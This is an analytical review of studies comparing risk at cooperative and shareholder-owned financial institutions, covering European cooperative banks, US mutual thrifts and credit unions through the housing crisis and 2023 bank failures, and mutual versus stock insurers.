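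The cooperatives earned less than the joint-stock groups before the crisis. Their return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' funds, averaged 11.1 percent in 2005 and 2006, about four percentage points lower. In 2007 and 2008 both earned about 6.5 percent. Between 2006 and 2008, lending grew more than twice as fast at the joint-stock groups as at the cooperatives. The cooperatives may have been more cautious, or they may have lacked the capital to lend more.

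Jaeger and colleagues calculated one standard deviation for each group from its returns between 2004 and 2011, so the 2006 scores already include the swings of 2008 and can't be treated as a prediction that the crisis confirmed. Because the standard deviation stays fixed, the fall in the score after 2006 reflects only lower capital and profits. The size of the cooperatives' lead is also uncertain, since the figure adjusted for country is 12 points in the paper's text and 22 in a table. The sample includes only groups that operated throughout the period, which leaves out any that the crisis destroyed.

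In *Les banques coopératives sont-elles plus résistantes*, Bazot, Jeffers and Ouyahia found much the same pattern among 113 European banks from 2005 to 2014. Cooperatives were more robust in 2008 and 2009, and again in 2011 and 2012, during the European debt crisis. Systemic banks, whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, were less robust than others. An earlier paper by Ouyahia, *Resilience des banques cooperatives* (2017), used a panel of the same size from 12 countries to examine whether a cooperative's close relationships with borrowers make up for its managers' weaker incentives. A higher score during a crisis suggests that they may, but it doesn't show whether the cooperative lent better or whether its customers or other banks in its group absorbed the shock.

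The long period of low interest rates that followed shrank banks' margins, because loan rates fell while banks found it hard to pay savers less than zero. Kuc and Teplý studied 739 cooperative and 234 commercial banks in 11 European countries from 2009 to 2015. The cooperatives' average z-score was 86.3, against 34.0 for the commercial banks. The cooperatives' score also rose as they built up capital, while the commercial banks' score stayed roughly level.

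Kuc and Teplý found that commercial banks cut their provisions, the sums they set aside for loans they expected to go bad, while cooperatives kept theirs nearly constant as a share of loans. They suspect that shareholders pressed commercial banks to protect short-term profits. If so, the commercial banks looked healthier in their accounts than they were, and the true difference in safety was larger than the z-scores show. But provisions can also fall because loans have improved, or because a bank recognised heavy losses early and has fewer left. Over the whole period, provisions averaged slightly less at the cooperatives, at 0.60 percent of loans compared with 0.67 percent at the commercial banks.

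The regressions in the same study favour cooperatives, but the size of the estimates is hard to trust. After adjustment, the cooperatives' z-score is 109 points higher than the commercial banks' when Kuc and Teplý cap the most extreme values, and 49 points higher when they don't. They included only banks with figures for every year, which excludes banks that failed or merged during the period. German and Italian banks made up 77 percent of the cooperatives, so the result is weak evidence about countries such as the Netherlands or Finland, which had one cooperative each in the sample.

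More recent work offers less direct evidence about ownership. *Cooperative financial institutions* (McKillop, French and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, describes financial cooperatives as a safe haven for deposits, but savers may trust deposit insurance or the group behind a local bank rather than the bank's caution in lending. *European Co-Operative Banks in 2024* (Groeneveld, 2025) reports that the average Tier 1 ratio at cooperatives reached a record 19.1 percent in 2024, a figure published by the industry's own association. This ratio divides a bank's core capital by its risk-weighted assets, so it can't be compared with the 6.84 percent of total assets in Hesse and Čihák's sample.

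### Legal form and actual business

A bank with a cooperative charter doesn't always operate like a cooperative. Several European groups built investment banks or sold shares in a subsidiary while local members kept formal control. Jaeger and colleagues call this hybridisation and sort the 18 cooperative groups by its extent.

| Type of group | Examples | z-score in 2006 | Average change by 2008 |
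|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hybrid | Portugal's Crédito Agrícola, Italy's local credit cooperatives | 23.7 | −6.0% |
| Mid-hybrid | Rabobank, Desjardins, Crédit Mutuel | 62.9 | −5.7% |
| High-hybrid | Crédit Agricole, Austria's Raiffeisen group | 22.1 | −29.4% |
| Joint-stock | Barclays, Deutsche Bank | 19.4 | −24.6% |

Most of the cooperatives' overall lead came from the seven mid-hybrid groups, and with so few groups, one or two unusual cases could change the ranking. The high-hybrid groups, which were most like listed banks, did no better than the joint-stock groups. The simplest cooperatives began with scores only slightly above those of the joint-stock groups, and their scores kept falling after 2008 while the others recovered. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the simplest cooperatives struggled to raise capital because they could sell new shares only to their local members.

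*Alternative classifications of Italian banks* (Catturani and Dalpiaz, 2017) tested the same idea on 509 Italian banks from 2005 to 2013. Italian law recognises two kinds of cooperative bank. The 375 credit cooperatives in the sample were mostly small and local, while the 43 *banche popolari* included some large regional banks. The paper compared the legal classification with three others, based on whether members owned the bank, whether it was local and independent, and whether it belonged to one of the country's five largest banking groups.

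Member-owned banks had z-scores about 20 percent higher than other banks, after adjusting for size, costs, sources of income and the crisis years. Banks in the five largest groups had z-scores about 30 percent lower than the rest. Whether a bank was local made no significant difference.

Catturani and Dalpiaz conclude that ownership and how a bank operates explain its risk better than its legal label. Their figures support this only in part. The legal labels accounted for 19.3 percent of the variation in scores, against 17.1 percent for member ownership and 17.4 percent for membership of a large group. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the labels sort the banks into three categories instead of two, but these numbers give little reason to think the labels are worse.

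The result came from the *banche popolari*, which scored about 60 percent higher than commercial banks after adjustment, while the small credit cooperatives did not differ significantly from commercial banks. Before adjustment, the credit cooperatives had scored well above commercial banks, so their apparent safety was associated with their size, region or other characteristics. This doesn't rule out an effect of ownership, since member ownership may keep a bank small.

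### The effect on rival banks

A cautious bank could still make the banking system riskier by weakening its competitors. The economist Charles Goodhart, cited by Hesse and Čihák, suggested in 2004 that banks that don't maximise profit might make financial systems more fragile. A cooperative that offers cheap loans takes the safest customers or forces rivals to match its prices. Commercial banks with thinner margins then build up capital more slowly, or turn to corporate and investment banking, where income is less stable.

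Hesse and Čihák found some evidence that weak commercial banks are less stable where cooperative banks have a larger market share. In the full sample, an extra ten percentage points of market share for cooperatives was associated with a z-score about 5 points lower at the 25th percentile of banks and about 2 points lower at the 75th. In the euro area, the effect on weak commercial banks was close to zero. Most of their other estimates show no harm to the average commercial bank, and the average bank of any type was generally more stable where cooperatives had a larger share.

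Later studies suggest the opposite. Catturani and Dalpiaz report that Chiaramonte, Poli and Oriani found in OECD data from 2001 to 2010 that cooperatives made banking systems more stable, but only during the crisis and only where their market share was large enough. Catturani and Dalpiaz's own results suggest that Italian commercial banks were more stable in provinces where credit cooperatives had a larger share of branches, although the evidence was only weakly significant.

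The direction of cause is uncertain in all of these comparisons. Commercial banks that are already weak may lose customers to cooperatives, so the cooperatives' larger market share could be a result of that weakness rather than its cause. Hesse and Čihák acknowledge this problem but treat market share as given because their data cover too few years to test for it.

### Group support, rare disasters and cause

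Many European cooperative banks belong to networks that rescue members in trouble, so a local bank's accounts partly reflect the strength of its neighbours. All 637 German cooperatives in Hesse and Čihák's credit-rating data had the same A+ rating from Fitch. The banks are unlikely to have been equally sound, so Fitch was probably rating their network's support.

Hesse and Čihák think rescues explain only a small part of cooperative banks' steady profits, because networks usually step in only under extreme stress. That may be right about profits in a normal year, but extreme stress is also when a bank's earlier risks become visible, and a rescue then hides what would have happened to the bank on its own. Support also exposes the banks to each other's losses. A hundred local cooperatives can each look safe while all of them depend on one central institution, and an average of their separate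 scores does not measure that shared risk. Hesse and Čihák say a fuller assessment would need to measure how losses coincide across banks.

Beccalli and Viola, in *European cooperative banks*, compare looser networks with more integrated groups, using data on 2,258 euro-area cooperatives from 2013 to 2023. They examine efficiency, market power and credit quality. The comparison can help show how organisation matters among cooperatives, but it can't isolate the effect of member ownership because it includes no commercial banks.

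Each of these studies covers only about a decade, so most would miss losses that occur about once in fifty years. Restricting a sample to surviving banks makes such losses even easier to miss. Even so, the failures that did occur don't always contradict the averages. Catturani and Dalpiaz report that nine Italian cooperatives were in special administration or liquidation in 2014, compared with five joint-stock banks. Cooperatives made up about four-fifths of the banks in their sample, so they were in trouble less often than their share of the sample would suggest.

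None of these comparisons can establish that ownership caused the difference in risk, because adjusting for size and income doesn't remove selection or differences in how supervisors treat the banks. A change in ownership imposed by law would be better evidence. France turned all its savings banks into cooperatives in 1999, but Hesse and Čihák used the reform only to relabel the banks in their data. Even a study of that reform would have compared cooperatives with savings banks rather than with shareholder-owned banks.

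## American thrifts and credit unions through the housing boom and bust

American thrifts allow a closer comparison than European banks do, because mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts follow the same regulations and the fall in house prices after 2006 hit both kinds at the same time. Balla and colleagues counted how many of 1,160 thrifts open at the end of 2006 failed from 2007 to 2013. Among the 743 mutuals, 17 failed (2.3 percent), compared with 48 of the 417 shareholder-owned thrifts (11.5 percent).

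The sample leaves out thrifts with more than $10 billion in assets, including Washington Mutual and IndyMac, the best-known thrift failures of the crisis. It also leaves out thrifts less than five years old and those owned by insurers, brokers and other companies outside the industry. The rest failed about as often as small commercial banks, at 5.6 percent compared with 5.7 percent, so thrifts as a group were not unusually safe.

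The two kinds of thrift already looked different when house prices began to fall. The table gives their averages at the end of 2006.

| | Mutual | Shareholder-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (% of assets) | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Annual profit (% of assets) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Home loans (% of assets) | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| Construction and land loans (% of assets) | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Growth over the previous three years (%) | 11.8 | 38.6 |
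| Later fall in house prices in the home state (%) | 14.9 | 16.5 |

Mutual thrifts had more capital and fewer loans to property developers than shareholder-owned thrifts, and they were in states where house prices fell slightly less. Any of these differences could have kept them open regardless of who owned them.

### The failure model

To adjust for such differences, Balla and colleagues used a probit model. It gives each characteristic of a thrift a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of failure:

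P(failure) = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the characteristics, and the constant a and the weights b are the values that best fit the actual failures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any total into a probability. The characteristics include a thrift's size, capital, profit, overdue loans, uninsured deposits and mix of property loans at the end of 2006. They also include the worst rise in unemployment and the worst fall in house prices in its home state over the next seven years. Ownership is coded as 1 for a mutual and 0 for a shareholder-owned thrift.

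After adjustment for other characteristics, shareholder-owned thrifts were a little under three times as likely to fail as mutuals, down from five times as likely before adjustment. An otherwise average thrift had a 4.6 percent chance of failing if it was shareholder-owned and a 1.7 percent chance if it was mutual. These estimates start from the 2.47 percent chance of failure when every characteristic, including the 64 percent share of mutuals, is set to the sample's average. (The actual failure rate was higher because failures were concentrated among thrifts far from the average.) Changing the share of mutuals to zero adds 1.91 percentage points according to the paper's text and 2.09 points according to its table. The estimates here use 2.09, which matches the published weight on ownership, −0.431.

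Ownership affected a thrift's chance of failure about as much as the strongest financial warning signs did. Lowering capital by one standard deviation added 2.25 percentage points to the average thrift's chance of failure, and raising construction and land loans by one standard deviation added 2.18. Home loans had no significant effect, although the crisis began in housing. Balla and colleagues infer that small thrifts mostly avoided the worst mortgages and instead lost money on loans to developers.

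Of the 81 thrifts with more than a fifth of their assets in construction and land loans, 20 failed. Shareholders owned 67 of the 81. But heavy construction lending doesn't explain the whole difference in failure rates between mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts. Among the thrifts outside this group, 8.6 percent of the shareholder-owned ones failed, compared with 2.1 percent of the mutuals.

A large amount of interest that borrowers owed but had not paid, and that the lender had still recorded as income, predicted failure among mutuals but not among shareholder-owned thrifts. Recording this interest makes a lender's profits look better and delays the admission that a loan has gone bad. The finding would fit the worry that a mutual's managers can hide trouble from members who rely on the accounts they prepare. With only 17 failed mutuals, though, a few thrifts could have produced the result.

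### The risks thrifts took during the boom

The failure model adjusts for construction lending, so it leaves out any effect that ownership had on that lending. Balla and colleagues therefore also tested how much risk thrifts added during the boom.

They started with the thrifts open at the end of 2001, when both kinds made few construction loans, and measured how the 1,123 that survived had changed by the end of 2006. They adjusted for each thrift's starting size and capital, its supervisor and the growth of house prices in its state. Mutuals differed from shareholder-owned thrifts on all four measures:

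- They raised the share of their assets in construction and land loans by about 1.8 percentage points less. The average rise was 2.6 points.
- Their assets grew about 19 percentage points less over the five years. Average growth was 38 percent.
- Their z-scores were about 60 percent higher.
- They were less likely to use brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers and place with whichever lender pays well. These let a lender grow quickly, but the savers may leave as soon as another lender pays more.

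Construction lending is the most convincing of the four because it predicted failure in the failure model. Growth over the three years before the bust had no significant effect in that model, so slower growth is weaker evidence of caution. Ownership and the other controls explained only 5 percent of the variation in how much construction lending rose, so many mutuals must have expanded it more than many shareholder-owned thrifts did.

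Mutuals also seem to have made better home loans. Balla and colleagues compared the highest share of home loans in trouble at each thrift between 2007 and 2013, adjusting for size, construction lending and the local economy. That share was about 15 percent lower at mutuals, equivalent to 8.5 percent of loans in trouble instead of 10 percent.

### Takeovers and supervisors

More than a third of the shareholder-owned thrifts open in 2001 no longer existed by the end of 2006, mostly because of takeovers, compared with 4.3 percent of the mutuals. Balla and colleagues used a Heckman correction to check whether these exits distorted their results. The correction estimates each thrift's chance of surviving and uses that estimate to adjust the comparison among survivors. They found no sign of distortion in the results on construction lending and growth, but they did find it in the z-score result.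 After the correction, the mutuals' z-score advantage shrank to about 12 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

The correction may not be reliable for the z-score either. It requires a variable that affects a thrift's chance of takeover without directly affecting its risk, and one of the three that Balla and colleagues chose was profit in 2001. Average profit is part of the z-score formula, and a thrift that was profitable in 2001 was probably still profitable over the next few years. It seems best to put little weight on the z-score in either direction and rely on construction lending.

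Results also varied by supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress abolished after the crisis, supervised 735 of the 1,160 thrifts in the failure study. Of these, 12.7 percent of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, compared with 2.9 percent of the mutuals. After adjustment, the estimate still favours mutuals but is not statistically significant, partly because the model adjusts for construction lending. Among thrifts under the OTS, 55 shareholder-owned thrifts and three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in construction loans.

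Among thrifts with supervisors other than the OTS, the adjusted difference in failure between mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts is statistically significant. But the estimates for the two groups of thrifts are too imprecise to show that ownership mattered more there than under the OTS. Mutuals had significantly fewer bad home loans only under the OTS, the reverse of the pattern for failure. The paper is a preliminary working paper, so its estimates may change.

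### Mutuals with outside shareholders

Sixty-seven mutuals had sold a minority stake to investors, and only one of them failed. About eight would have failed at the rate of shareholder-owned thrifts.

When one of these thrifts pays a dividend, the depositors' holding company usually gives up its part. This makes the shares more attractive, but also gives investors a reason to press for dividends from money the thrift could have kept as capital.

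These hybrids behaved a little more like shareholder-owned thrifts than other mutuals did. Their assets grew by an average of 24 percent over three years, about twice the average for all mutuals but well below the 39 percent at shareholder-owned thrifts. They had 4.7 percent of their assets in construction and land loans, only slightly more than the average mutual. Their capital was 12.7 percent of assets, almost the same as for mutuals in general, although they could raise it more easily. If mutuals hold large buffers only because they cannot sell shares, the hybrids' buffers should have been noticeably smaller than other mutuals'.

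The members' majority of votes may not be what kept hybrid thrifts cautious. Investors had reason to buy shares only in thrifts that looked sound. Some mutuals also use the hybrid form as a step towards full conversion. One that wanted to grow very fast could have converted fully before 2006, and if it then failed, it would be counted as a shareholder-owned thrift.

The thrift results help to choose between the explanations for mutuals' caution. If mutuals were safer only because their depositors were also their owners, deposit insurance should have removed most of the difference, since it protected most of the depositors' money. But the difference was still large. Capital can't explain all of it either, because the failure model adjusts for capital. Mutuals' managers may have been cautious because they wanted to keep their jobs and had no shares to gain from. Selection could also explain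 the difference, if the thrifts that remained mutual were the ones that never wanted to grow quickly. The result is not limited to one boom, since studies of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s also found shareholder-owned thrifts riskier than mutuals.

### Subprime mortgages at banks and credit unions

All credit unions are member-owned, so researchers have to compare them with banks. Li and van Rijn (2024) found in *Credit Union and Bank Subprime Lending in the Great Recession* that 23.6 percent of the mortgages commercial banks made in 2006 were subprime, compared with 3.6 percent at credit unions. Their data covered almost 6,500 banks and 2,500 credit unions over 14 years, according to *Lending practices of banks and credit unions*, an article from UW–Madison, where they did the research.

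The meaning of these figures depends on how "subprime" is defined. *Safe Bet* (van Rijn 2020), which gives the same percentages, counts a mortgage as subprime if its interest rate was more than 3 percentage points above the yield on a Treasury bond of similar length. The UW–Madison article instead describes subprime borrowers as people with low credit scores, heavy debts, small down payments or a record of missed payments. These definitions can disagree. For example, if the Treasury yield is 5 percent and two lenders make the same loan to the same person, one at 8.2 percent and the other at 7.8 percent, only the first loan is subprime by price, although both are equally risky. Credit unions typically charge less for mortgages, so some of the gap may reflect their lower prices rather than safer lending.

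Lower prices don't easily explain the change over time. The subprime share at banks was 9.7 percent in 2004 and more than doubled by 2006, while the share at credit unions was 3.6 percent in both years. Mortgage companies and other lenders that take no deposits had an even higher share than shareholder-owned banks, at 41.5 percent in 2006.

Li and van Rijn tested whether the difference remained after adjusting for size, loan mix, profits, capital, sales of mortgages to investors, borrowers' characteristics and local economic conditions. They also compared how much the subprime share changed at each kind of lender between 2004 and 2009, which cancels out any fixed difference between them. Van Rijn reports that banks still did about five times as much subprime lending as credit unions after the adjustments.

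Bank loans also went bad more often. In 2009, borrowers were behind on 7.25 percent of the mortgages that banks held, compared with 1.97 percent at credit unions. Banks wrote off 3.95 percent of their mortgages and credit unions 0.55 percent. These rates cover only the loans each lender kept. Banks had sold 58.4 percent of their mortgages to investors in 2007 and credit unions 20.6 percent. When a sold loan went bad, the buyer took the loss, so a bank could make a bad loan without raising its own loss rate.

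Van Rijn counts 331 bank failures and 64 credit union failures from 2009 to 2011, though the two industries had roughly equal numbers of firms. The credit union count may leave out losses at the industry's central institutions. *From Wall Street to Main Street* (Ramcharan, Van den Heuvel and Verani, 2013) links those losses to the collapse of the market for asset-backed securities.

Li and van Rijn argue that a credit union considers its borrowers' welfare because they are also its owners. A mortgage that is likely to end in foreclosure hurts a member even if the lender profits from it. Deposit insurance would not weaken this explanation, unlike the argument about depositors who own the residual claim. Van Rijn also points to pay. Performance determined 23.3 percent of chief executives' pay at community banks but only 7.2 percent at credit unions. This fits Rasmusen's theory that managers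 are cautious when they can't collect the profits of a gamble, which doesn't depend on any special concern for borrowers. Comparing credit unions that pay their managers in different ways might distinguish between the two explanations.

Van Rijn was the senior economist of the Credit Union National Association (CUNA), the credit unions' trade association, when he wrote *Safe Bet*. In an article for CUNA, he claimed that the financial crisis would probably never have happened if credit unions had dominated the market. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because credit unions made only 2.15 percent of American mortgages between 2004 and 2006, and lenders with so small a share can turn away borrowers whom an industry serving the whole country could not. The journal article is a better guide than either of the pieces for the cooperative movement, although van Rijn was behind all three.

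### Rules, loans and borrowers

Credit unions and banks operate under different rules, as well as differing in ownership and tax. *Credit Unions and Low-Income Areas* (Wilkinson, 2025) describes limits on the interest that credit unions may charge, on their business lending and on who may join. The limit on business lending is especially important here, because loans to developers did the most damage at thrifts, and a credit union could make fewer such loans even if its managers were willing to take the risk.

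Banks and credit unions make different kinds of loans. In Li and van Rijn's data, commercial loans made up 27 percent of the average bank's loans and 4 percent of the average credit union's. Consumer loans, such as car loans, made up 5 percent at banks and 46 percent at credit unions. The average mortgage was $220,000 at banks and $120,000 at credit unions, although borrowers had similar incomes. Banks were also larger, even after Li and van Rijn removed those with more than $10 billion in assets. Across the whole industry, credit unions held $870 billion in assets in June 2009 and insured banks held $11.9 trillion, according to Matz's (2009) Senate testimony for the credit unions' regulator.

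The borrowers may have differed too. NCRC (2009), an advocacy group for lending in poorer communities, examined mortgages from 2005 to 2007 and found that banks did better than credit unions on 65 percent of its measures of fair lending, which included the share of loans that went to women, minorities and people with low or moderate incomes. If credit unions lent less to people who were paying subprime rates elsewhere, their loans would look safer partly because they left out those borrowers. Van Rijn answers that many loans to such borrowers were predatory and did more harm than good. He may be right, but a low share of subprime loans doesn't show that credit unions offered the same people better ones.

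Cororaton (2018), in *Banking on the Firm Objective*, found that credit unions' lending grew by 15 percentage points more than that of commercial banks after the recession. She compared lenders that faced similar borrowers in the same small areas and had suffered similarly in the crisis. Tax advantages, regulation and better information about borrowers did not explain the difference. Credit unions accepted lower profit margins to keep lending. They had made fewer risky mortgages during the boom, but their lending in the recovery is some evidence that they were not simply avoiding risk. A plausible explanation is that they were serving their members.

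### Loan losses when unemployment rises

In *Withstanding a Financial Firestorm*, Smith and Woodbury looked at how much loan losses changed as unemployment rose and fell between 1986 and mid-2009. Comparing losses in a single bad year can mislead if one kind of lender had riskier borrowers to begin with.

According to the main estimates reported in American Banker's *Real Difference*, when unemployment rose by one percentage point, overdue loans rose by 21.3 percent at banks and 11.2 percent at credit unions. These increases are proportional, so a bank with 2 percent of its loans overdue would go to about 2.4 percent, and a credit union to about 2.2 percent. If each extra point of unemployment had the same proportional effect, a five-point rise in a deep recession would multiply overdue loans by about 2.6 at banks and 1.7 at credit unions.

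Loan write-offs rose by 20.9 percent at banks and 16.2 percent at credit unions, a smaller gap than for overdue loans. Smith suggested that credit unions may admit losses sooner, or that they could have collected more of what borrowers owed. The report's summary describes credit unions as about 75 percent as sensitive to economic shocks as banks, which is close to the ratio for write-offs, but the ratio for overdue loans is closer to half.

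Smith attributes credit unions' safety to member ownership and their closeness to their members. Their mix of loans could also be responsible, since car loans and loans to property developers respond differently to a recession. The report found that credit unions had not become noticeably riskier as they opened membership to wider groups. If lending only to people with a common employer or neighbourhood had been the main source of their safety, wider membership should have made them riskier.

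The Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions for the industry, published the work. Vermont Credit Unions' *Filene Report* (2010) relays its recommendation that regulators consider lower capital requirements for credit unions, a change that would benefit the industry. But an earlier study by the same two economists, covering 1986 to 2000, won some agreement from the banks' lobby, the American Bankers Association. The association's Keith Leggett accepted that credit unions generally had a lower risk profile, according to BenefitsPRO's *Study Shows Credit Unions Need Less Capital Than Banks* (2002). He objected only to making predictions from historical data.

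### Failure rates in calm years

Credit unions did better than banks in the crisis, but not in every period. Credit Union Watch's *Commercial Bank and Credit Union Failures* (2018) summarises a study by Luis Dopico and James Wilcox that counted 2,165 failures of credit unions and 1,904 of commercial banks from 1980 to 2016. An average of 0.44 percent of credit unions failed each year, compared with 0.48 percent of banks. Credit unions failed at a higher rate than banks in the calm years from 1994 to 2007, and over the longer period starting in 1971.

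Size explains much of this. Wilcox, in *Determinants of Credit Union and Commercial Bank Failures*, found that from 1981 to 2005 credit unions generally failed more often than banks overall but less often than banks of a similar size. This is possible because small lenders fail more often and credit unions tend to be small. The invented figures below illustrate this, in failures per 1,000 lenders a year.

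| | Small lenders | Larger lenders | All lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit unions (80 percent are small) | 6 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Banks (20 percent are small) | 8 | 2 | 3.2 |

By one of Wilcox's measures, the smallest credit unions were riskier than banks of similar size. He estimated each lender's chance of failing within a year and counted how many had a chance above 0.1 percent. Among lenders with less than $25 million in assets, 44 percent of credit unions were above that level, compared with 21 percent of banks. Small banks had strengthened much more than small credit unions over the previous two decades. But among lenders with $25 million to $250 million in assets, only 3 percent of credit unions were above it, compared with 9 percent of banks. No credit union with more than $250 million in assets failed in the whole period.

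He also found that holding more home mortgages tended to make a credit union more likely to fail and a bank less likely to fail, so the same loan mix may not carry the same level of risk for different lenders.

Credit union failures also cost less. Wilcox's *Credit Union Failures and Insurance Fund Losses* (2005), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares what failures cost the two deposit insurance funds from 1971 to 2004. Credit unions cost their fund an average of $18 a year for every $100,000 of insured deposits, while banks cost theirs $73. The worst years matter too, because a deposit insurer can handle a steady series of small failures much more easily than many large ones at once. The worst year for credit unions was 1982, at $82, and the worst for banks was 1988, at $395.

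Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox explain in *Credit Union Capital Insolvency and Mergers Before and After Share Insurance* that before 1971, a credit union member's savings were legally a share of ownership, not a debt. A credit union in trouble could therefore repay members late or only in part without failing. Thousands of banks failed in the Great Depression and no credit unions did, partly because credit union members could take losses that would have bankrupted a bank. The record from the 1930s is therefore poor evidence that credit unions lent more carefully. Failure counts since 1971 are easier to compare, because federal insurance guaranteed members' savings and made them more like ordinary deposits.

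### The bank failures of 2023

The most recent wave of large bank failures came from rising interest rates and depositor withdrawals, and had little to do with bad loans. When rates rise, a bond or mortgage that pays a lower rate loses value. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 2 percent a year loses about 23 percent of its value if new bonds pay 5 percent. A lender can avoid recording that loss by holding the bond until it matures, unless withdrawals force it to sell sooner.

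Regulators seized Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion in assets, in March 2023, and Signature Bank two days later. CU Times' *Economists CUs Financially Strong as Analysis of Bank Failures Begin* (2023) reports that 94 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and 90 percent at Signature were uninsured. Depositors with that much at risk have a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. At credit unions, only about 8 percent of deposits were uninsured.

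Three credit unions failed in 2023, at a cost of just $1.4 million, according to *NCUA Vice Chairman Kyle S. Hauptman Statement on the Board Briefing* (2024), but the industry also had large losses it had not yet recorded. *Interest Rate Risk at US Credit Unions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that recognising those losses would have cut the industry's net worth by 40 percent in early 2023. The largest credit unions had the worst losses. A run like the one at Silicon Valley Bank was nevertheless unlikely, according to the paper, because insurance covered most credit union deposits.

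Credit unions had taken a good deal of interest-rate risk, and their depositors gave them time to wait it out. Member ownership may partly explain this, since credit unions mostly serve ordinary households with savings below the insurance limit. But the protection depended on who the depositors were, and a shareholder-owned bank with similar depositors would have had it too. Very few credit unions relied heavily on large accounts. In figures that CUNA compiled for the end of 2022, 799 banks but only 11 credit unions reported that at least 40 percent of their deposits were uninsured.

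## Mutual and stock insurers

Mutual insurers compete with stock (shareholder-owned) insurers on more equal terms than credit unions do with banks. Born, Gentry and colleagues (1998), in *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance*, note that American mutual and stock insurers pay the same taxes, so a tax advantage can't explain a difference in risk between them.

An insurer takes risks with both the policies it sells and the investments it buys with the premiums. Policies are riskier when claims are hard to predict, as with medical malpractice insurance, or when one event can produce many claims at once. The earliest known American insurer, a mutual, began insuring houses in Charles Town, South Carolina, in 1736. It failed four years later, when a fire destroyed more than 300 houses, according to *What It Means to be Mutual* (Powell, 2017), written for the mutual insurers' trade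 association. An insurer's investments are riskier if it buys shares or the bonds of weak companies.

Capital protects policyholders against both kinds of loss. A mutual can't sell shares, but it can pay another insurer to take over part of its risk. It can also issue surplus notes, a form of debt that counts as capital because the insurer needs a regulator's permission to repay it.

### How much claims vary

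The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Lamm-Tennant and Starks (1993), in *Stock versus Mutual Ownership Structures*, studied American property-liability insurers, which cover risks such as home damage, car accidents and lawsuits. They found that the variance of the loss ratio was higher at stock insurers than at mutual insurers. They used annual ratios from 1980 to 1987, at most eight per insurer.

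They also found that stock insurers sold relatively more insurance in riskier states and in riskier types of insurance. Mutual managers may have avoided unpredictable business out of caution. But the pattern could also come from why mutuals were formed, since many began as associations of farmers or mill owners who wanted to insure their own property and had no reason to cover anything else. That explanation would also fit Hansmann's theory that mutuals survive in the businesses that suit them.

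The insurance that mutuals sell still reflects their origins. In 2015, by Powell's count, mutuals and the companies they owned collected 79 percent of premiums for farm insurance and 64 percent for home insurance, but only 10 percent for aircraft insurance. Their market share was 62 percent in Wisconsin and 27 percent in Florida, which is prone to hurricanes.

An insurer's loss ratio can also be steady because the insurer is large. Born and colleagues found that in 1991 mutuals were larger than stock insurers in five of the eight lines studied, although stock insurers were larger overall.

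Dividends to policyholders can also make the loss ratio look steadier. Suppose an insurer collects premiums of 100 every year and pays claims of 60 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, so its loss ratio swings by 20 points. Now suppose it returns 10 to policyholders in the good year. If the researcher subtracts dividends from premiums, as Born and colleagues do, the good year's ratio rises to 67 percent and the swing shrinks to 13 points, even though the claims are no more predictable.

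### What insurers do after a bad year

Born and colleagues studied how insurers reacted to poor results between 1984 and 1991, using records from almost every American property-liability insurer. They compared each insurer's loss ratio in a line and state with the average there, then looked at how much it collected in premiums the following year. In simplified form, their model is:

log P = a log P₋₁ + bR + c(S × R) + other terms

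P is this year's premiums and P₋₁ is last year's. R is the logarithm of the insurer's loss ratio last year divided by the state average, so it is positive if the insurer did worse than average. S is 1 for a stock insurer and 0 for a mutual, so c is the difference between their reactions.

The estimate of c was negative in all eight lines of insurance, ranging from −0.029 for home insurance to −0.092 for damage to private cars. If a stock insurer and a mutual both had loss ratios twice the state average, this difference in reaction would leave the stock insurer with 2 to 6 percent less in premiums the next year. Stock insurers owned by mutuals typically reacted about half as strongly as other stock insurers.

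Born and colleagues conclude that stock insurers are much quicker to leave unprofitable markets, which seems too strong for a difference of 2 to 6 percent. Their model uses the logarithm of premiums, which is undefined for an insurer that left a state completely, so it mainly captures insurers that stayed but shrank. It also can't separate prices from the number of policies, so a mutual that kept all its customers could look the same as one that lost some but charged the rest more.

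Still, the result suggests that a mutual was somewhat less likely to withdraw from its policyholders' state after a bad year. Continuing to sell insurance where its results had been poor could make the mutual less safe. Its members may also have disagreed about whether to leave an unprofitable state, because policyholders in a profitable state would gain if it left, while those in the unprofitable state would have to find another insurer.

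Mutuals didn't always stay in a market when conditions became difficult. The cost of lawsuits rose sharply in the mid-1980s, affecting medical malpractice and general liability insurance most. Between 1984 and 1991, stock insurers' share of malpractice premiums fell from 58 to 40 percent, while mutuals' share stayed at 17 percent. But in general liability, mutuals' share fell from 11 to 5 percent, proportionally more than stock insurers' share, which fell from 87 to 52 percent. Groups of businesses that insured themselves took over some of the market.

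Stock insurers tended to have higher claims than mutuals for the same amount of premiums. This fits the traditional view that mutuals choose their customers more carefully, although they may instead attract safer ones. It was unclear whether members received the savings from lower claims, and neither kind of insurer was consistently more profitable.

### Guaranty funds

A guaranty fund pays policyholders' claims if their insurer fails, much as deposit insurance repays a bank's depositors. American states passed the laws creating these funds in different years between 1969 and 1982. This makes the funds' effect on risk easier to study than that of federal deposit insurance, because a national event is less likely to explain a rise in risk that follows each state's law.

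Lee, Mayers and Smith's *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (1997) tested whether insurers made riskier investments once a guaranty fund existed, measuring risk by the proportion of an insurer's portfolio held in company shares. The working-paper version, Mayers, Lee and Smith's *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (1996), reports that investments became riskier after the laws creating these funds passed, but that the increase was statistically significant only at stock insurers.

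As with thrifts under deposit insurance, this fits the explanation based on managers' incentives better than the one based on policyholders also being owners. If mutuals were cautious because their policyholders own them, a guarantee should have removed much of that caution. Members may have wanted more risk after the guarantee but been unable to make their managers take it.

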